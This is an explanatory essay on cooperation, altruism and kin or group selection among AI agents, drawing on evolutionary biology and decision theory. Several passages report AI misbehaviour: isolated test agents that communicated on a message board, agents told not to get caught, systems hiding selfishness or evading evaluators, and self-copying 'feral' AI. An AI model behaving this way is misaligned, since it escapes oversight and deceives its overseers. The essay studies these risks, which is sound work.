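# Cooperation and in-group behaviour in multi-agent AI systems, and which social traits carry over from biological groups

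## What counts as cooperation, altruism and in-group behaviour

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of AI programs whose actions affect one another. The programs divide up work, trade and exchange messages, sometimes without anyone having planned it. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a security test talked to each other on a message board. Researchers describe such groups with words from the study of animals and people, such as cooperation, altruism, in-group favouritism and loyalty. Biologists and psychologists have defined most of these words fairly exactly, but some have several definitions, so an act can be altruistic in a biologist's sense and selfish in a philosopher's.

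Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes their training in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. Developers then train it to follow instructions, first by showing it examples of instructions with good answers and then through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a general method in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. For language models, the reward usually reflects which answers people prefer. Once the model is in use, its weights (the numbers that store what it learned) stay fixed. It can still adjust to the text in its prompt, but the adjustment lasts only while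 that text is there.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools or messages. Game theorists use the word more loosely, for anything that picks actions according to a strategy, and some experiments on AI cooperation follow them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, the agents are short Python programs that large language models (LLMs) wrote before play began. Before language models, researchers mostly studied multi-agent systems using reinforcement-learning agents, which started with no knowledge and had to learn from reward alone that other agents were worth watching. An agent built on a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about social life.

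### Two agents and one budget

Willis and colleagues motivate their experiments with the example of an online service that limits how many requests it will answer. Many AI assistants share the service, each working for a different user. An assistant can grab as much as possible for its own user or hold back, and if too many grab, the service slows for everyone. Two agents are enough to show how the main concepts differ. Suppose agents A and B work for different users and share an allowance of 100 database requests an hour, 50 each.

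Suppose two agents, A and B, both get an error if they send a request in the same second, so A sends only in even seconds and B only in odd ones. This is coordination because each agent matches its actions to the other's, both gain, and neither has a reason to break the pattern once it exists.

Suppose A has cleaned up a table of results that B also needs. Posting it in a shared folder takes A one request and saves B three. A would get further with its own task by not posting it, and the same is true of B and its own results. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines cooperation as one party bearing a cost, c, so that another receives a benefit, b. Posting the table fits this definition. If the database stored recent answers and B could reuse some of A's, B would benefit at no cost to A, and this would not be cooperation in Nowak's sense. *Social semantics* (West,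 Griffin and Gardner, 2007) gives a similar example, an elephant whose dung feeds beetles, and doesn't count it as cooperation either. Its definition is still wider than Nowak's, because it covers any behaviour that natural selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient, including behaviour that also benefits the actor.

Altruism is helping that leaves the helper worse off overall. If A posts its table and gets nothing back, A has been altruistic and ends up one request behind. But if B returns the favour an hour later because A helped, A finishes two requests ahead, and an observer who stopped counting before then would have wrongly recorded altruism. Biologists count offspring over the helper's whole lifetime, which is why West and colleagues hold that "reciprocal altruism", the standard name for taking turns at helping, isn't altruism at all. An AI agent has no offspring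 and no obvious lifetime, so whoever runs the experiment has to choose what to count (requests, points, finished tasks) and over what period, and those choices can determine whether the same behaviour is recorded as altruism.

In-group favouritism requires a third agent. Suppose B and C want the same table, and posting it for either one would take A the same number of requests and save the recipient the same amount. If A posts it for B, which has the same team label as A, but withholds it from C, which doesn't, A has favoured its in-group. If helping C took more requests than helping B, A might just be saving requests. Favouritism is a difference between two treatments and doesn't measure how generous either one is. An agent that helps its own team one time in ten and never helps outsiders is biased, but it isn't generous to either group.

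Group orientation, which means giving weight to the success of the group as such, leads to the same behaviour as altruism in some situations but not in others. Suppose agent A cares about how many tasks it and agent B complete in total. If B is close to finishing and A is not, A gives B some of its requests. If A is the one close to finishing, it uses up B's share. An agent that was altruistic towards B would also give B requests in the first case, but it would not use up B's share in the second.

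### The donation game and the public goods game

The table-posting example is an instance of the donation game. Each of two players decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay c so that the other gains b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the outcomes, counted as requests gained or lost, are these:

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
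| A does not pay | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B helps, A gets 3 by keeping its request and 2 by giving it up to help B. If B does not help, A gets 0 by keeping its request and −1 by giving it up. So A does better by c, one request, if it declines to help, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both decline and get 0, when each would have got 2 if both had helped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. Each agent does best by defecting (game theory's word for not cooperating), but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

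Not every prisoner's dilemma is a donation game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses one in which two altruists get 11 points each, two selfish players get 5 each, and a selfish player who meets an altruist gets 20 and leaves the altruist with 0. An altruist therefore gives up 9 points when the other player is altruistic and 5 when the other player is selfish. In a donation game the loss is the same in both cases, which makes the game convenient for experiments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version with b = 2 and c = 1, and adds one point to every payoff to avoid negative scores. The added point doesn't change which action earns more.

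Nowak applies the same arithmetic to a whole population in which any two members are equally likely to meet. If i of the N members are cooperators, a cooperator earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average and a defector earns bi/(N − 1). In a group of ten agents with five cooperators, and with b and c as before, cooperators average about 0.33 and defectors about 1.67. Each agent would average 2 if all ten cooperated and 0 if all ten defected. In any mixed group, defectors earn more than cooperators, but the group's average payoff falls as the share of defectors rises.

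With more than two players at once, the usual model is the public goods game. Each player can put one unit into a common pot, the pot grows by some multiplier, and all players share it equally, whether they contributed or not. Here are the payoffs for one agent in a group of four, with a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1:

| Number of others who contribute | Agent contributes | Agent keeps its unit |
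|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The agent's unit becomes three, and the agent gets back a quarter of that, 0.75 units. It therefore always loses 0.25 units by contributing, but everyone would again be better off if everyone contributed.

In a group of two, though, an agent that contributes 1 gets back half of the tripled amount, 1.5, so it gains by contributing whatever its partner does. Contributing is a net loss only if the multiplier is smaller than the number of players. A lone contributor in a pair still ends up behind its partner, with 0.5 against 1.5, and some biologists have called such behaviour "weakly altruistic" for that reason. West and colleagues, who work through this case, object that the contributor would have had 0 by holding back, so it has served its own interest, and that comparing it with its partner is the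 wrong test. The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. An agent that ends up with less than the others has made a sacrifice only if it could have got more for itself by acting differently.

### Behaviour, disposition and motive

Suppose the log shows that A posted its table and lost a request by doing so. Someone might conclude that A helped B, that A is a cooperative agent, or that A cares about B. The log supports only the first claim, which is about A's behaviour.

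Claims about behaviour are the easiest to establish because they need only a record of who did what and an accurate account of the payoffs. Claims of biological altruism are entirely about behaviour. Sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's offspring, which makes them about as altruistic as an organism can be. They presumably do this without conscious thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological altruism notes.

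A disposition is a tendency that holds up when circumstances change. Psychologists argued for decades over whether stable traits or situations explain more of what people do, and Ferrarotti and colleagues think the same question should organise research on AI agents. They treat the training as the "person" and the prompt and the other agents as the "situation". The situation can have a very strong effect. Willis and colleagues asked each of three language models for strategies in social dilemmas, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" in some prompts and "selfish" or "opportunistic" in others. Each model produced both sorts, 512 of each for every game. Someone who saw only the strategies from the "altruistic" prompts might conclude that the model was altruistic, when it was mostly following instructions. Ferrarotti and colleagues add that behaviour that emerges among agents in one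 context may disappear in another, since their weights haven't changed. To support a claim about disposition, researchers therefore need to test the same model with different wordings, partners and stakes, preferably without hinting at the behaviour they hope to see.

Claims about motive are even harder to establish. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define a motive as altruistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit another person. Someone who helps a colleague in order to look good wants the colleague to benefit, but only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how Batson's group tried to distinguish altruistic from self-interested motives. Students watched what they believed was a live transmission of a woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. Some were free to leave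 if they declined, while others would have had to watch eight more rounds. The experimenters raised empathy in some students by making Elaine's values and interests seem similar to theirs. These students remained willing to take her place even when they were free to leave, which is not what we would expect if people help only to end their own discomfort. When the shocks they would receive were clearly painful, however, their choices fit the pattern expected from self-interest. Defenders of egoism also reply that leaving might not have ended the students' discomfort, and that the students may have known this.

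Identifying motives takes that much ingenuity with humans, so a transcript is unlikely to settle what motivates a language model. Tewolde and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before acting and found that they justified most decisions at least partly by their own payoff. But the models had been instructed to pursue selfish goals, so their stated motives may do little more than repeat the instruction. Written reasons are also a kind of behaviour. They are useful evidence, but they may not describe what produced the action.

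Biologically altruistic behaviour and altruistic motives can each occur without the other. The ants help without any motive. A parent who loves a child for the child's own sake has an altruistic motive, but caring for the child typically increases the parent's own reproductive success, so the care isn't altruistic in the biologist's sense.

### Where a social trait can come from

Showing that an agent has a social disposition does not establish where that disposition came from. The source could be natural selection, inborn bodily drives, the incentives of the situation, or learning from what others do or what people have written.

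Selection and the prospect of a return can both help explain the same behaviour. Vampire bats die if they go without food for more than a couple of days, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Researchers found that the bats shared mostly with close associates, and more readily with those that had recently shared with them. Selection probably explains why bats have the habit, and the prospect of a return meal explains how sharing benefits the donor. West and colleagues insist on separating what a behaviour contributes to survival and reproduction from the mechanism that produces it in the animal.

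Incentives can produce cooperation without any biology. Every model that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout in one-off social dilemmas. When the players could sign contracts, with payments that depended on what each player did, cooperation became common. In the running example, if B agrees to give A two requests each time A posts a table, posting leaves A one request better off. Any system that can work out its payoffs and act on them will post. Strictly speaking, the contract removes the dilemma, and A helps only as long as the contract lasts.

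Learning does not require a biological learner either. Reinforcement-learning agents came to learn by watching a teacher, although they had no built-in tendency to imitate and no explicit models of one another (Ferrarotti et al.). Watching earned them more reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to produce the behaviour. Language models can also learn social patterns by learning to predict human text, which is full of people keeping promises, returning favours and siding with their own groups.

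Piccinini and Schulz (2019), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches to altruism, say it matters somewhat whether a concern for others came from reward. If an organism acquired a desire for another's welfare because it benefited from having that desire, they still count the desire as altruistic, but only "non-classically" so. Their classification depends on what evolution selected the learning mechanism for, whereas engineers designed the reward that shapes a language model. Even if a language model has desires, the scheme would need changes before it could classify them.

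A social trait that depends on incentives or learning could therefore appear in AI systems without evolutionary ancestors or bodies. Training on human text complicates this, because the text also describes traits that in people depend on natural selection and bodily drives. For example, a mother's attachment to her child has deep biological roots, but a language model can learn how attached mothers talk and act without having that biology. The model's behaviour would then have a different cause from the mother's, and it might not persist under the same pressures.

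## Why evolution produced helping, and whether its causes act on AI systems

Natural selection eliminates helpers in Nowak's population of cooperators and defectors who meet at random. Defectors always earn more, and if earnings turn into offspring, their share grows each generation until no cooperators are left. Animals do help one another, so real populations must differ from this one in some way that matters. Biologists have worked out several such differences, each with a condition on b and c, the benefit and the cost of helping. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the donation game above, the ratio c/b is one third.

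These conditions describe what natural selection favours, so they apply to AI systems only if something like natural selection acts on those systems. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition, which requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring resemble their parents. The definition doesn't mention DNA, and Nowak likewise allows reproduction in his models to be genetic or cultural.

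Copying is the closest thing to reproduction for a language model. When demand grows, a developer runs the same weights on more machines. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count this as replication, along with distillation (training a new model to imitate an older one's outputs). A running copy inherits its weights exactly, but what a successor inherits is much less predictable because the developer may change the data, size and training methods all at once.

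Training differs from selection because it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights. Reward changes what that model tends to do, without rival models leaving more or fewer descendants. A model can therefore learn to help during training, much as an animal learns within its lifetime, whether or not the conditions for selection hold.

### Helping relatives

A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread even if the helper loses by it, because the sister may carry the same gene. Hamilton (1964) expressed this mathematically in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*. Relatedness, r, is the share of genes that a relative is expected to have inherited from the same ancestors. If the helper loses c and the relative gains b, copies of the helper's genes gain r times b through the relative, so selection favours helping when rb > c, which is known as Hamilton's rule. Selection tends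 to increase what Hamilton called "inclusive fitness", which is the number of offspring an individual would have had without its neighbours' help or harm, plus its effects on the number of offspring they have, with each effect multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour.

| Recipient | r | rb − c, with b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 2 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | −0.25 |
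| First cousin | 1/8 | −0.625 |

At these values, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling. For it to favour helping a cousin, the cousin's gain would have to be more than eight times the helper's loss.

Animals need some way of directing help to relatives, but it can be crude. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton cites observations that herring gulls accept strange chicks placed among their own for two or three days after hatching, but drive strange chicks away by the end of the first week. He attributes this to chicks beginning to wander at about that age, when a parent that couldn't tell them apart would start feeding other gulls' young. An animal whose relatives mostly live nearby can do without recognizing them, since being more generous close to home has a similar effect.

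Testing the rule in the wild is hard because losses and gains have to be measured in offspring. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) uses a long-term study to show that birds that help raise others' young are less likely to survive, but notes that hardly any such tests exist for cooperatively breeding vertebrates.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by breeding simulated robots, for which they could set b, c and r themselves. Each group had eight small wheeled robots and eight food items in an arena 50 centimetres square. Robots earned fitness by pushing food to a white wall. A neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of its 33 connections. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether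 the robot kept a reward worth c for an item it delivered, or got nothing while the other seven split a reward worth b.

Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups of eight. Robots with higher fitness were more likely to pass on their genes, which the program recombined and mutated. To control relatedness, the researchers filled some groups with identical clones (r = 1), others with robots drawn at random (r = 0), and the rest with mixtures. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations. They used a detailed physics simulation because running hundreds of generations of physical robots would have been impossible.

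The robots started with random genes and at first shared about half of their food. Where r was greater than c/b, sharing rose until it was nearly universal, and where r was smaller, sharing almost disappeared. Where the two were equal, the average stayed near one half and individual populations drifted in either direction, as expected when selection favours neither more sharing nor less. Many mutations had large effects on behaviour, which violates an assumption in Hamilton's mathematics, but the rule predicted the outcome every time. The robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters, so neither ability is necessary for kin selection.

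Sharing in this test was a built-in switch, but in earlier experiments robots helped through physical work. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an arena where a robot could push a small token alone to earn a point for itself, or push a large token with at least one other robot to earn a point for all ten robots in the group. According to a later review, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones.

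In all of these experiments, the researchers calculated a fitness score and used it to choose the parents. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) used no such score. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid of 100 by 100 tiles and ate plants that each contained 20 units of energy. Living and moving used up energy, and agents died when they ran out. An agent with at least 85 units could use 30 to produce one offspring, which received a slightly mutated copy of its parent's neural network. Agents did not learn during their lives. They could also give a neighbour 20 units of energy, which did not help the giver survive.

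The researchers then made life harder for infants, for instance by reducing the energy they got from food, so that a meal was worth more to an infant than to its parent. In worlds where being fed lengthened infants' lives the most, agents fed each other more and directed more of the feeding to their own young. The benefit of being fed accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, on a logarithmic scale. This relationship weakened when agents could no longer tell which infants were their own. It weakened further when offspring appeared at random places instead of beside their parents, so living near relatives mattered more than recognising them.

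Digital agents can evolve altruism when programmers give them heredity, mutation and death. For two running copies of a language model, having identical weights is not enough to set r = 1 and expect kin selection to make them help each other, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule compares a partner with the rest of the population. Waibel and colleagues' random groups had a relatedness of zero because their members were no more alike than robots from different groups. If every agent on a service runs the same model, helpers have no rival type to outbreed, so selection can't make helping more common. For kin selection to work, help would also have to produce more copies of the weights that led to it. When agent A posts a table that saves agent B three requests, B's user gets an answer sooner, but the number of copies stays the same.

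The condition could hold in a hypothetical market where two companies' models compete for contracts, customers renew with whichever model's agents finish more work, and copies of one model help each other but not their rivals. That model would gain customers and therefore copies, with rb − c = 2 in its favour. However, its copies would need some other reason to start helping, the behaviour would have to carry over into successor models, and a developer who noticed the advantage could train models to help each other in much less time than selection would take.

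### Returning favours and keeping a reputation

Unrelated animals also help each other, sometimes across species. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Trivers proposed that selection can work against cheaters, who take help and give none, if helpers direct their help to those who return it. He applied the model to warning cries in birds, to human friendship and exchange, and to cleaning symbioses, in which one animal removes parasites from another.

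Nowak's version of this theory uses tit-for-tat, a strategy of helping in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Let w be the probability that two players meet again after each round, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c every round, for an average total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets b once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

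In the running example, if nearly everyone already plays tit-for-tat, the chance of another round, w, must exceed one third for tit-for-tat to earn more than defection. If w is one half, a pair plays two rounds on average, so a tit-for-tat player earns 4 with another tit-for-tat player, and a defector earns 3 against a tit-for-tat player. If w is one quarter, they earn about 2.67 and 3, so the defector does better. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, tit-for-tat players lose a point whenever they meet a defector, so w must exceed one half for them to earn more than defectors.

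An accidental defection can also lead two tit-for-tat players into a long series of retaliations. A more forgiving version of the strategy avoids this by still helping after a defection with probability 1 − c/b (two thirds here). Agents that work through software tools would often need to be this forgiving, since a failed upload looks just like a refusal to share.

Reciprocity requires more of an animal than kin selection does, because an animal can't reward another for helping unless it remembers who helped. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports on 100 robots that evolved for 500 generations without any memory. When each robot's partner was its clone, helping became common in ten separate simulations. When partners were random, the robots actively avoided helping, so they helped less often than they would have by accident.

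A language model's memory of a partner has to come from the conversation so far or from notes that the system stores and supplies again. Developers can easily provide either. The probability that two agents meet again, w, depends on the work. Two agents that share a database for a month will meet many times, while an agent that a user runs for one task and then shuts down may never meet its partner again.

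Reciprocity doesn't require selection. An agent that can estimate w and wants to finish its own task has a reason to help a tit-for-tat partner whenever w > 1/3, so the same inequality can guide its planning. Experiments with repeated games can test whether language models behave this way. As an evolutionary explanation, reciprocity has the same gap as kin selection, because a returned favour gives agent A more requests but doesn't make more copies of its weights.

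Reputation extends the idea to partners who never meet twice. Suppose cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and let q be the probability of knowing a stranger's record. Two cooperators who meet gain b − c each. A defector gets help from a cooperator only when the cooperator doesn't know its record, so it gains (1 − q)b on average. Cooperators therefore do better if q > c/b, so the threshold is again one third. Nowak thinks only humans use reputation in its full complexity, because it takes language to spread gossip and a good memory to keep track of the group.

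AI agents have the language needed to share reputations, and a platform could publish a log of everything they do, which would bring q close to 1. But it is hard to decide which agent a record belongs to. A defector can escape its record by restarting under a new name, and one copy's good record is weak evidence about another copy of the same model whose user has told it to be ruthless. Reputation does affect how many copies of a model exist in one setting, the market, where customers choose models that have served people well and developers run more copies of those models. That process rewards helping users, though, so an agent that sets aside its own user's requests to help another agent might well be chosen less often.

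### Competition between groups

Defectors can do best within every group even though groups with many cooperators do better than groups with few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of vervet monkeys that call out when they see a predator. A caller puts itself at risk, but a group with many callers is more likely to survive than a group with few. Darwin suggested that something similar might explain self-sacrifice in humans, and biologists have argued ever since about how often such group advantages matter.

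In Nowak's model, individuals help only members of their own group and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring stay in the group. A group that reaches its maximum size, n, may split in two. When it does, another group dies out, so the number of groups, m, stays the same. If splits are rare and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, selection favours cooperators when b/c > 1 + n/m. With b/c = 3, n has to be less than twice m, so if the maximum group size is ten, there must be at least six groups.

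Nowak also gives a rule for populations in which individuals interact only with fixed neighbours. Cooperators can survive in clusters if b/c is greater than the average number of neighbours. With b/c = 3, agents in a ring with two neighbours each would meet this condition, but agents on a grid with four would not.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built selection between groups into the training of reinforcement-learning agents. In one of their games, five agents collect apples, which stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply. Cleaning earns no reward, and self-interested agents usually defect in games like this. Each agent had one network that chose its actions and another that added an internal reward based on how well all the players were doing. The action networks evolved according to each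 agent's own score. All five players used the same reward network, and reward networks evolved according to the group's total score. This solved the dilemma without anyone designing the social motives by hand.

A company that tried out many teams of agents and kept only the team that finished the most work would also be selecting groups. It wouldn't need to meet Nowak's condition, which weighs competition between groups against competition within them, because agents don't reproduce inside a team and so defectors can't take it over from within. Selection between groups is therefore the easiest of these routes for developers to recreate, and they could do so without intending to produce helpful agents. This selection would favour helping within the team, but it could equally favour teams that take resources from everyone else.

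### Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens their efforts to control what they build. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

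He illustrates the process with a story about businesses. One company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they generally perform better, and others copy them. Companies gradually stop checking decisions that have gone well for months or years. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and many generations can pass in minutes. Careful developers can't prevent this by building altruistic agents, because less altruistic ones will outcompete them.

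Hendrycks also thinks that the mechanisms behind human altruism might fail with AI or turn it against people. The conditions above show how this could happen, with cooperation flourishing among AI systems while it declines with humans. Reciprocity between an AI system and a person depends on the person having something worthwhile to return. If the system loses 1 by helping someone who can give back at most 0.8, then c/b is greater than 1, and no chance of meeting again is high enough for reciprocity to favour helping. Kin selection, if it operated at all, would favour help between copies of an AI system, to which humans are not related. Selection between groups could favour teams of AI agents that cooperate closely and leave people out.

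Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that selection applies to AI using Lewontin's definition, which also covers a farmer breeding cattle, but his conclusion that it will produce selfishness requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. They compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Developers similarly decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

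They accept that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also think market competition can make technology safer. Aviation became much safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about safety and accidents ruined reputations. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and its engineers don't understand its inner workings, but breeders managed to steer what they bred for most of history without knowing any genetics. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, blind selection could make them dangerous.

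One objection is that a selfish system might realise what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who claims that selection creates selfishness, but it gives less support to the idea that domestication works. Boudry and Friederich mention at the start, but then set aside, the possibility that a system might seek power or try to preserve itself because doing so is useful for almost any goal. If training produced such a tendency, developers who removed only the systems they caught would be selecting for concealment. The comparison with dog breeding is therefore strongest for traits that developers can observe.

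Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, from November 2026, addresses the problem of what developers can observe. In the model, an aligned instance (a single running copy) uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to make more copies. AI systems' dependence on people isn't enough to favour aligned ones, because of the free-rider problem of the public goods game. If aligned systems make humanity richer, all AI lineages benefit, including those that contributed nothing, but only the aligned lineage gives up resources.

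Alignment can still spread because copies of one model share weights and computers, so one fault can stop thousands of them, and people then decide which to restore. In an invented example, each self-directed instance leaves four copies in a normal month and each aligned instance leaves one. In a month with a failure, people restore only the aligned instances, one for one. A lineage of 100 self-directed instances grows to 400 in a normal month and disappears in the failure. A fully aligned lineage stays at 100. A lineage in which each instance has an even chance of being aligned grows to 250 in the normal month and still has 125 after the failure. The mixed lineage does better in the long run than either pure type, although the example doesn't assume that any instance reasons about human welfare or decides to cooperate.

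Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no alignment unless people can tell, with some minimum accuracy, which instances helped them. They compare this accuracy to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Accurate judgement directs people's support towards the lineages that helped, just as relatedness directs the benefits of helping towards other carriers of the helping gene. The AI systems must also keep needing people. Once they can recover from failures well enough on their own, selection favours no alignment even if people judge perfectly.

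Either condition can break down over time. Checking what AI systems do takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so people have an incentive to leave it to others. Strict control can fail too. If evaluation is imperfect and penalties are very heavy, a system can gain more by evading the evaluators than by complying, and alignment that humans impose tends to fade once the restrictions end.

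The model makes the dispute more precise but doesn't settle it, because it works out the consequences of a set of assumptions and includes no measurements of how real AI populations grow. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection doesn't automatically produce selfishness, and Lo and Zhao agree that humans still have considerable influence over which systems get copied. But that influence protects people only while they judge AI behaviour accurately and the systems depend on their support.

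### Cooperation between copies of one model

Hamilton noted that clones are the only relatives that can be almost certain of carrying the same gene. Copies of a language model look like an extreme case of this, but they did not inherit a tendency to help each other from ancestors who left more copies by helping. If they cooperate because they are copies, it must be for a different reason, possibly that they are likely to make the same choice.

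Copies of a model face a dilemma about helping each other only when they have different goals. Two copies working on one user's task both gain when either makes progress. Suppose instead that agents A and B run the same model but work for different users. Each must decide whether to help the other without knowing what the other will do, and B makes the same choice as A with probability p, whichever choice A makes.

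If A helps, B also helps with probability p, so A's expected payoff is pb − c. If A doesn't help, B helps only when their choices differ, which has probability 1 − p, so A's expected payoff is (1 − p)b. Helping has the higher expected payoff when pb − c > (1 − p)b, or (2p − 1)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, p must be greater than 2/3.

| Probability of the same choice, p | A's expected payoff if it helps | A's expected payoff if it doesn't |
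|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The inequality is Hamilton's rule with 2p − 1 in place of r. Both quantities measure how much more likely a helper is than a non-helper to have a partner who helps. Hamilton's rule predicts which genes will spread, whereas the inequality for copies is meant to determine what an agent should do, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

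Evidential decision theorists accept the reasoning. They hold that an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, counting the choice itself as evidence. If A decides to help, B has probably decided to help too, because it is a copy with the same weights and a similar prompt. When p is 0.9, the expected outcome is 1.7 requests if A helps and 0.3 if it doesn't, so A should help.

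Causal decision theorists reject this because they count only what an action causes. B chooses on another machine without seeing A's choice. Whatever B chooses, A has one more request if it doesn't help, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. These theorists often compare such cases to an imaginary gene that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Giving up cigarettes would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. Likewise, A's decision to help would be evidence that B will help too, but it wouldn't make B help.

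Evidential theorists point out that when p is close to 1, pairs of copies that reason evidentially get 2 each, and pairs that reason causally get 0. Causal theorists answer that members of the successful pairs were lucky in their partners, and that each could have had 3 by keeping its request. If the program is deterministic and both copies receive the same input, no run could produce that outcome, so evidential theorists say it was never available. Causal theorists maintain that A's choice still has no influence on B's. Both sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether a correlation that an agent can't affect should guide what it does.

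Anyone who accepts the evidential argument still needs to know p, which is easy to overestimate. Language models usually choose among likely next words partly at random, so even identical copies with identical prompts can give different answers. In practice the prompts also differ, because each copy has its own user, task and history. Past agreement can also be misleading. Suppose each copy helps 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Their choices match in about 90 per cent of games, far above the two-thirds threshold, but B is just as likely to help when A doesn't as when A does, so A loses one request by helping and gains nothing. The argument supports helping only if B's behaviour varies with A's, for example because both respond in the same way to details of the situation.

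Even then, the argument covers only partners whose choices are correlated with A's. It gives A no reason to help a person or a differently trained model that will behave the same way whatever A decides. Some would also object that two copies of a model are one agent acting in two places, in which case A and B never faced a social dilemma.

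## Social traits that rest on bodies and inborn drives

Animals feed their relatives because they have an urge to, not because they work out rb − c. Selection explains why they have the urge. Much of the social life of mammals and birds depends on similar urges, in bodies that get cold, hungry and hurt. Language models have no such bodies, but they learn from text written by people who do.

### What bodies contribute

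Attachment starts before an animal knows much about the world. Within a day of hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and follows it from then on. The object is nearly always its mother, though goslings without a mother nearby have fixed on boots and boxes. The drive to stay close to its mother is inborn, but the gosling has to learn what she looks like.

Loneliness works somewhat like hunger. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, describes two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps regulate eating and drinking. One group becomes active when a mouse is alone and makes it seek company. The other becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions and produces the social equivalent of feeling full. The mice needed touch to satisfy this drive.

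People also find it unpleasant to be left out, even when little depends on it, as when strangers stop throwing them the ball in a computer game of catch. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, is involved in both pain perception and social behaviour. This overlap is weak evidence that exclusion literally hurts, because the region is also involved in reward, punishment and emotion generally.

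People want others to like them, often more than the practical benefits would justify. Most would be happier to hear that a film star secretly admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for them. Anger at unfairness can also be impractical. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people reject low offers, even though they lose money by doing so. Trivers counted this sort of anger, along with gratitude and guilt, among the adaptations that sustain reciprocal altruism.

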